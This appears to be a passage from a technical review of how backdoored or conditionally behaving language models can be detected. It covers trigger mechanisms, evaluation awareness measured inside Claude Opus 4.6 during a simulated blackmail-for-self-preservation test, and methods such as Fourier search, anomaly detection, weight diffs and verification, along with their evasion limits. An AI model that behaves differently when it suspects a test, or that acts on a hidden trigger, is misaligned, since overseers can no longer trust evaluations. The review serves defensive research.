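Lasnier and colleagues find that the trigger uses ordinary language heads, while Kulumba and colleagues find that ordinary language probes don't detect it. Both studied the 8B model, so model size can't explain the difference. The layers they examined can explain most of it. The probes fail in layers 17 to 26, while the heads that the French trigger shares with ordinary French include one in layer 27 and two in layer 30. The signal could therefore travel in a form the probes don't detect and reach the language heads only near the end of the model.

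Even in the late heads, the match with ordinary French is only partial. The most important common head in the 8B model had a cosine similarity of 0.37 between its average outputs after the French trigger and after a French context, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

Lasnier and colleagues rank late heads among the most important, whereas Kulumba and colleagues found only one sizeable contribution between layers 8 and 30, about 22% from the attention in layer 17, and it varied greatly between prompts. Differences in method may explain the disagreement. The first study used average activations and fake triggers, while the second used activations from individual prompts and random noise. The noise garbled six of the ten outputs checked, which can distort the measured effect of a component. Replacing the trigger with common English words gave similar results in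 later layers but very different ones at layer 3, where restoring the residual stream recovered 47% of the effect instead of 1%.

The two triggers seem to have more in common in larger models. The lists of ten heads for the French and German triggers shared three heads in the 1B model, five in the 8B model and six in the 24B model. Antoun and colleagues also found features that detected both triggers in 13 of 27 suitable layers of the 8B model, but in none of ten in the 1B model. They couldn't train SAEs reliably on the 24B model, so the findings about individual features may not extend to it.

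### A learned condition that nobody planted

A conditional policy can also depend on a concept the model has learned, such as whether a situation is a test. Nobody needs to plant this concept, and no fixed list of words defines it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for signs that a model recognises a test.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for it inside Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that describes activations in words. In an NLA, one language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to choose in advance which concepts the text should mention. The NLAs in the study explained 60% to 80% of the variance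 in the activations.

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. In one simulated test, the model is given information that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail the engineer or mention a test, but the NLA's description of the model's activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

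To measure this more widely, researchers in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sampled 50 positions from each response and counted the response as aware if at least one description clearly referred to a test. More than 5% of responses met this standard in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. The share was 26% on a well-known set of coding problems, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

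Nobody can directly observe whether the model treats a prompt as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect it. Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it. Making prompts look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they rewrote, although several of the differences were within the noise.

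The percentages are less reliable than these comparisons. If signs of awareness appear at 1% of positions, a sample of 50 will miss them about 60% of the time. If one description in 1,000 mentions a test by mistake, about 5% of responses will count as aware. NLAs also invent details, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than individual claims. They advise using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

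The steering result suggests that the model represents the condition at least partly along one direction, even though many words in a prompt may contribute to it, so a summary based on internal features could express it with a single term. NLAs can also reveal a concept without a list of candidates, although the researchers here were already looking for references to tests.

An NLA might still miss a planted string such as Gaperon's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that a model with an implanted trigger may be unable to put the trigger into words, even if other methods can detect it in the activations.

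### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

To follow a conditional policy, a model must both recognise a condition and act differently as a result. Open models offer some evidence on both.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from real conversations in six open models, although at least 93.9% of the models' outputs showed no sign of awareness of being tested. In the Olmo family, the distinction was present in the base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant. This suggests that a model can learn the distinction from ordinary text.

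However, the test prompts came from published benchmarks and the other prompts from chats, so the probes may have picked up differences in format. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found a similar problem when they asked open models to judge whether a text was a test. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random test above a random non-test (0.5 is chance). The best of 37 models scored 0.714. When the researchers varied format and purpose separately, the best score fell to 0.622, and one version of Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

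A policy that depended on format could still make tests misleading if tests were formatted differently from ordinary use. But the policy would rely on simpler cues than a general concept of being tested, and reformatting the prompts could disrupt it.

Nayan and colleagues also measured behaviour on 2,587 pairs of prompts. One model refused outright 16.5% of the time when the prompt presented the task as real and 10.7% when it presented the same task as hypothetical. In another experiment, 35 models complied with harmful requests 18.0% of the time on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response reduced this to 13.2%, and telling them instead that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. Behaving more safely only under test wouldn't explain the second reduction. The models may have become more cautious when a prompt stressed that the answer mattered.

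Steering experiments can change the internal condition directly, but *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a direction for evaluation awareness may overlap with one that controls refusal. Adding the awareness direction could then make a model refuse more often even if recognising a test played no part in the decision. The link between recognising a test and changing behaviour is easier to establish in a model that researchers have trained to act differently under test. In one such model, steering made it behave more as it does in ordinary use, even though the prompt still contained the test cue.

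## Which checks could find a rare conjunction or rule one out?

The researchers who studied Gaperon's triggers already knew what the triggers were, but an overseer usually has only a model, some prompts and perhaps a suspicion. Checks differ in what the overseer must already have and in how much they would rule out if they find nothing.

| Check | What it needs | What it can find | What a clean result rules out |
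|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier search | Many queries on a fixed list of features | Sets of features with large coefficients | Large coefficients of any order, but not a long AND |
| Estimating rare outputs | A named output and a distribution of inputs | The probability of that output | High probabilities under that distribution |
| Run-time flagging | The weights and some trusted prompts | A suspicious prompt when it arrives | Nothing about other prompts |
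| Comparison with a base model | The weights of both models | Words or neurons that fine-tuning singled out | Nothing with certainty |
| Formal verification | The weights and a precisely stated property | An input that breaks the property, or a proof that none exists | The behaviour on every input covered |

### Searching for large coefficients

The Goldreich-Levin algorithm finds every large Fourier coefficient of a function without examining all 2ⁿ sets of features. Unlike SPEX's decoder, it has no limit on order. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, describe it as a search that discards many sets at once:

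1. Start with one group that contains all sets of features, and choose a threshold τ for the squared coefficients of interest.
2. Take the next feature and split each group into the sets that contain it and the sets that don't.
3. Estimate the total squared weight of each new group. Discard a group if its weight is below τ, because no set in it can then reach the threshold.
4. Repeat for every feature. Each remaining group then holds a single set.

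If a function's outputs are +1 and −1, its squared coefficients add up to 1, so at each stage of the search at most 1/τ groups can have squared coefficients totalling τ or more. If one coefficient dominates a function of 100 features, the search needs about 200 estimates instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

The algorithm must estimate a group's weight without listing its members. Suppose the search has dealt with the first ten features, and a group consists of all sets that include features 2 and 7 but none of the other eight. The analyst draws one set of random values for the remaining features and two independent sets for the first ten, then queries the model on the two resulting masks. The analyst multiplies the two outputs together, then by x₂x₇ from each mask. The expected value of this product is exactly the group's weight, so averaging it over many trials gives an estimate.

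The search works very well for a parity. If a parity of 20 features raises the log-odds of a French reply by 5 on half of all masks, its coefficient has a size of 2.5, which is large enough for the search to find easily.

A long AND is harder to detect because it spreads its effect over 2ᵏ equal coefficients, where k is the number of features it combines. With k = 10 and an effect of 5, each coefficient is about 0.005 and its square is 0.000024. If the rest of the model's behaviour has a variance of 1, distinguishing a group of this weight from an empty one takes on the order of two billion pairs of queries. With 20 features, it takes about 2 × 10²¹ pairs.

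Other query methods face a similar obstacle. Even if the analyst knows which 20 features matter, they may not know which must be present and which absent. Every query that fails to match the pattern then gets the same answer, so it eliminates only one of 2²⁰ possibilities. Finding the pattern takes about 520,000 queries on average. The number of candidates grows faster when the trigger is a phrase. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 10¹⁴ three-token phrases.

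Most of the effort goes into finding a first prompt that triggers the behaviour. Once the analyst has one, finding the features responsible takes few queries. In a 100-feature prompt, removing one feature at a time takes 100 queries and identifies every member of a strict AND. If any 18 of 20 features are enough, no single removal changes the reply. The analyst can then go through the prompt once, permanently dropping each feature whose removal leaves the reply in French, until only 18 of the trigger features remain.

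Reing and colleagues apply the Goldreich-Levin search inside a network. Their features are the neurons of one layer, each recorded as active or inactive, and the function is the score of one output class. They set the function to zero on every combination of active neurons that doesn't appear in the data, because most combinations never occur in practice.

A search can report spurious interactions when only some combinations of neuron values occur. The Activation Spectroscopy paper gives an example with five neurons and only four such combinations. On those four, the output equals the value of neuron 3, but it also equals the product of all five values. Both sets of neurons get a coefficient of 1/8, so a plain search would report a five-way interaction where one neuron is enough. Activation Spectroscopy therefore rejects a neuron if combinations of those already chosen could replace it.

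On a test function of four variables, the method reproduced the true importance of each variable exactly, while none of eight standard attribution methods did. The smallest coefficient in that function was 1/8, so the test provides little evidence about how the method handles a long AND. If the data contain no triggered text, the method also treats the combination of neurons that the trigger would activate as zero, and the search cannot find it with any number of samples.

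### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

Ordinary testing can at least put an upper bound on how often a behaviour occurs. If n independent prompts produce no French reply, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a French reply to any such prompt is below about 3/n, whatever rule triggers them. Ten thousand prompts can therefore rule out rates above about 0.03%, but ruling out a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion prompts.

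In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether an analyst could estimate the probability of a very rare output without first observing it. If the output never appears in a sample, the sample gives an estimate of zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They fixed a distribution of inputs and a target token, and tried to estimate how often the model would rank that token first.

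Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target more likely, then weights each input to correct for the change. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest tokens, the method often finds no suitable input, so the estimate is zero.

Another of Wu and Hilton's methods splits each of the model's final activations into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. A thousand recorded activations give a million artificial ones, some of which may produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is generally false, and in practice it tends to overestimate rare probabilities.

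Parulekar and Liu instead reach the rare event in stages:

1. Start with many activations and score each by how close it comes to producing the target token.
2. Set a level that a fair share of them reach, record that share, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors and move the copies in small random steps, keeping only moves that stay above the level and remain plausible as activations.
4. Raise the level and repeat until the activations produce the target. The product of the recorded shares is the estimate.

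If half the activations pass each level, 30 levels are enough to reach a probability of one in a billion.

The tests used transformers with one, two and four layers and tokens whose true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method beat the recombination method in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. An overseer who fears a missed failure more than a false alarm might therefore prefer recombination, even though it is more biased.

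For a rare conjunction, the staged method needs a score that rises before the behaviour appears. If a neuron adds up 20 trigger features and subtracts 19 from the total, its sum before the threshold is such a score, because it rises with each added feature. The probability of a French reply doesn't work as a score, because it is the same with 19 trigger features as with none. Parulekar and Liu work at the last layer, after any such threshold.

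They also draw their artificial activations from a distribution fitted to recorded ones. If no recorded text contains the trigger, the fitted distribution can't reflect how often the trigger occurs or where it moves the activations. The estimate then describes how far ordinary behaviour might deviate, and a planted rule could make the true probability much higher.

Both methods require the analyst to name the output in advance, and their results hold only for the chosen distribution of inputs. Someone who knows the trigger could type it and produce the output even if its probability under ordinary use were 10⁻⁹.

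### Checking each prompt as it arrives

An overseer can wait for the trigger to appear in a prompt instead of searching for it. All the trigger's features are then present together, so the rarity of the combination no longer matters. The overseer still has to recognise that the model is processing that prompt in an unusual way.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compare each new prompt with a set of trusted ones. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how the loss on each prompt changes. For the new prompt, they use the model's own answer as the target. If the same internal machinery produces two answers, their losses tend to rise and fall together. They flag the new prompt if its loss has a low average correlation with the losses on the trusted prompts.

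They expect this to work because a planted behaviour must leave ordinary performance intact, or routine tests would expose it. The behaviour should therefore depend mostly on parameter changes that hardly affect the loss on trusted prompts, while ordinary answers depend on changes that do affect it.

In the language-model tests, the planted behaviour was a hostile reply. The simple trigger was a fixed tag, and the complex one was a user biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The table gives each detector's AUROC for separating triggered prompts from ordinary ones at the end of training (0.5 is chance).

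| Model and trigger | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to evade activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The new method has its largest advantage on the software-engineer trigger, which comes closest to a conditional policy because no fixed string defines it. With the fixed tag, it already scored between 0.987 and 0.999 at the earliest checkpoint, when the planted behaviour was still unreliable.

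A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. Keenan and colleagues mention, as one option, a threshold that flags 5% of trusted prompts. If a trigger appears once in a million prompts, the method would flag about 50,000 harmless prompts at that threshold for every triggered one. They suggest running their method on candidates already picked out by a monitor that uses less compute, partly because their method requires many passes through the model and gradient calculations.

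The model's internal processing must also be normal on the trusted prompts, which is harder to establish than whether its answers are correct. If the model has a conditional policy of acting differently in safety tests, and an overseer takes all the trusted prompts from such tests, the method will treat the test behaviour as normal.

A less demanding check can be used when the suspected component is an adapter, a small set of weights added to a trusted model. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) runs clean prompts through the adapter and selects the 5% of its attachment points whose activations vary least. It then rejects any new prompt that causes large spikes at those points, concentrated on a few tokens. On 75 adapters for five model families, the method rejected 98.49% of prompts containing a trigger and made few errors on clean ones. It needs the adapter's weights and some clean prompts,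 but no examples of a trigger.

Obidov and Guo also describe composite triggers, which are planted rare conjunctions. Each trigger places several keys in different parts of a prompt and works only when all of them are present. Their spike score depends on a few tokens standing out, so it may work less well for a condition spread over many ordinary words.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

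If someone planted the trigger by fine-tuning a public model, an analyst can subtract the original weights and examine what changed. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovers words of the trigger this way without running the suspect model.

The method looks for the tokens that the changed weights respond to most. For each token, it records the internal vector that the token normally produces in the base model and multiplies this vector by the change in the early-layer matrices that take it as input. The length of the result is the token's score.

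These raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning for any purpose amplifies similar directions. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and ranks tokens by how many standard deviations their scores lie above their clean averages.

In the experiments, the trigger made a model agree with a user's wrong suggestion about a capital city. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 candidates. Across two families of small models, the top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. The training data also included decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but came with honest answers, so a method that only detected special phrases could have returned a decoy.

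This matters for long conjunctions because the method scores each token separately. A model that follows a ten-word rule has to detect all ten words, so each might stand out on its own in a list of 49,152 tokens, whereas a search for the whole combination would have to cover about 10⁴⁷ sequences. However, Khilar expects the method to work least well for common words, such as those in a trigger made of ten ordinary words. The models tested had at most about half a billion parameters, and earlier weight-based classifiers were much less accurate on larger models. Khilar also tested attacks designed with the method in mind, and for two kinds of attack it never ranked a trigger token first.

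The score doesn't show how the trigger works either. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still succeeded 97% of the time. The early layers contain a trace of the trigger, but the behaviour doesn't depend on the weights where it appears.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, look mainly for the behaviour rather than the condition that triggers it. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including a fixed reply, an unrelated topic worked into answers, and a negative view of one person. Their best method takes the directions in which the changed weights write most strongly, estimates how each direction would affect the output, and lists the tokens it favours. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the planted behaviour was among the first ten tokens on such a list. An overseer of the French-replying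 assistant might see French words on a list and know what to ask about, but still not know which features cause the switch.

The ranking measures how visible the behaviour is to someone who already knows which word to look for. A real auditor would have to pick that word out of lists for many layers, some of which also contain unrelated tokens.

Petrowitsch and colleagues added a control that most such work lacks. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. One version of their method, which searches for words the model has learned to recognise, ranked the trigger as high in these harmless models as in the backdoored ones. A high-ranking word is therefore only a candidate, and the auditor still has to test whether it changes the model's behaviour.

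This result need not contradict Khilar's success in separating triggers from decoys, because the comparisons differ. Khilar compared a trigger with decoys within one model, and the phrase that changed the answer left the stronger trace. In a model trained only on harmless phrases, one of them can still rank first.

Comparisons of activations and outputs can also reveal fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on a narrow subject changes its activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated text, and that an analyst can identify the subject from the change. The traces are much weaker after broader training, and Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained test models may not be realistic. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that some backdoors left almost no such trace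 on ordinary text but were still visible in the weights. None of the methods they tested withstood every attempt at evasion.

Auditors can also compare individual neurons between models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) match each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its earlier version, and interpret the neuron from the texts that activate it and the words it promotes. They report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours, and that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons already had. That reuse is consistent with the finding that Gaperon's triggers use ordinary language heads.

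Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some appeared to use backdoor-like mechanisms. Training may therefore create a hidden conditional behaviour that nobody intended.

All these comparisons need a reference model without the behaviour. The developers of Gaperon planted its triggers during the original training, so no clean base exists. The same problem arises when a model learns a condition from ordinary text. The distinction between tests and real conversations was already present in the base version of Olmo, so subtracting the base would cancel it out.

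### Guarantees for every input

A condition's rarity doesn't matter in verification, which covers what a network can do on any allowed input. Common verifiers pass ranges of values through the network instead of single values. For the earlier neuron h, which is 1 only when all ten trigger words are present, the log-odds of a French reply are −4 + 5h. A verifier computes that h can range from 0 to 1, so the log-odds can reach 1. It therefore cannot certify that the assistant always replies in English, even though a sample of 1,000 uniform masks would quite possibly contain no French reply.

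The ranges a verifier computes can be too wide. Suppose one neuron is active only on texts in capitals, another only on texts in lower case, and each adds 3 to log-odds that start at −4. The true maximum is −1. A verifier that treats the neurons separately includes the impossible case where both are active, and computes a maximum of 2. In a deep network, many such errors can accumulate, and the verifier may then raise an alarm because its bound is loose, not because there is a real trigger.

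An overseer may also want to know which features are responsible. A sufficient explanation is a set of features that settles the decision regardless of the rest, known as an ordinary certificate in the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The smallest one for a French reply is the whole trigger, while for an English reply it is the absence of a single trigger feature. If the allowed changes include adding words, an exact explanation of an English reply would therefore reveal part of the trigger, even if nobody had seen a French reply.

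Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, ask how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient explanation. They study networks that add up separate components,

F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T),

where each f_T is a neural network that reads only the features in a set T, and the decision depends on whether F is at least 0.

When every component depends on a single feature, the number of verification queries needed to find the smallest explanation grows in proportion to the number of features. Each feature can lower the score by some maximum amount, regardless of the others. An analyst can therefore let features vary one by one, starting with those that can lower the score least, and stop before their combined effect could change the decision. The features still held fixed form the smallest explanation.

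When features interact, the harm from freeing one depends on which others are free, so the features have no fixed ranking. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem is then as hard as for general neural networks, even if each component takes at most a fixed number of features as input. Its complexity class is Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Under standard assumptions, the worst case requires exponentially many verification queries, and each query is NP-hard.

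A function with only low-order interactions can therefore still be hard to check. Even if an overseer had an exact summary with no interactions above pairs, finding the input with the highest output could be very hard, because the maximum-cut problem, an NP-hard problem about dividing a network in two, is a special case of this search. If the summary were just a sum of single-feature effects, the overseer could find that input by including every feature with a positive effect.

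An otherwise intractable check can become tractable, depending on the number and arrangement of interactions. Refaeli and colleagues give an algorithm for components with limited overlap. They also offer a stricter definition of sufficiency, under which a shared feature can take a different value in each component.

The stricter definition can make an explanation include more features than necessary, as one of the paper's examples shows. Two components share feature 2. If the feature is 0, they contribute −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the decision is safe without fixing feature 2. Under the stricter definition, one component may use 0 while the other uses 1. The worst total is then −4, so the explanation has to include more features. However, the stricter definition lets the analyst bound each component separately. On nine benchmarks, the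 resulting explanations were still much smaller than those of standard greedy methods.

The design of these networks specifies which features can interact, unlike that of a transformer. The guarantees also cover only one input at a time, and often only small changes to it. They show that sparse structure can make exact checks possible, but an overseer would have to establish that a language model has such structure on every input, which a high R² on random masks can't do.

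### When detection is possible in principle

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study detection as a game. An attacker starts with a yes-or-no function and receives a trigger drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker must change the function's answer on the trigger while changing it on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender then sees the altered function and an input, and must judge whether that input is the trigger.

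With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of success is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC is the VC dimension of the class of functions that both sides know the function belongs to. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, and so measures how flexible the class is.

The defender can detect the trigger by finding other functions in the class that agree with the given one on many random inputs, then taking a vote of their outputs on the suspicious input. Because the attacker has changed the original function very little, the vote usually matches that function's output. If the given function's output differs from the vote, the input is probably the trigger.

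Rarer exceptions are easier to detect in this game, whereas in query search they are harder to find. The class of ANDs over 100 features has a VC dimension of 100. With exceptions on one input in a million, VC · ε is 0.0001, so the defender almost always succeeds. A network with eight billion weights has a VC dimension of at least roughly eight billion. At the same exception rate, the product is at least about 8,000, and the formula no longer guarantees that the defender does better than chance. The benefit of rarity therefore depends on knowing that the model belongs to a limited class.

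The theorem also depends on the trigger being random. A real attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary inputs would almost never contain, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, when computing power is limited, a defender can efficiently protect any class of functions that is efficiently learnable from examples. For small decision trees on uniform inputs, defence is even easier than learning, because the defender can inspect the tree. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves. A leaf at depth 20 or more receives at most one input in 2²⁰, so all such leaves together receive fewer than one input in 1,000. A defender who flags every input that reaches such a leaf will seldom flag an ordinary input, but will catch any trigger that requires 20 features to have particular values. The defender needs no examples of triggered inputs, because the rare condition is visible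 in the tree's structure.

There is no comparable rule for neural networks in general, and cryptographic results limit what any efficient inspection can guarantee. Khilar notes that these results apply when someone constructs a model's weights directly. Someone who plants a trigger through training data can only use a condition that training can learn, and Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an inspector with full access to the weights could reconstruct such a condition. A 20-feature AND is easy to learn from triggered examples, so by this argument an inspector should in principle be able to recover it.
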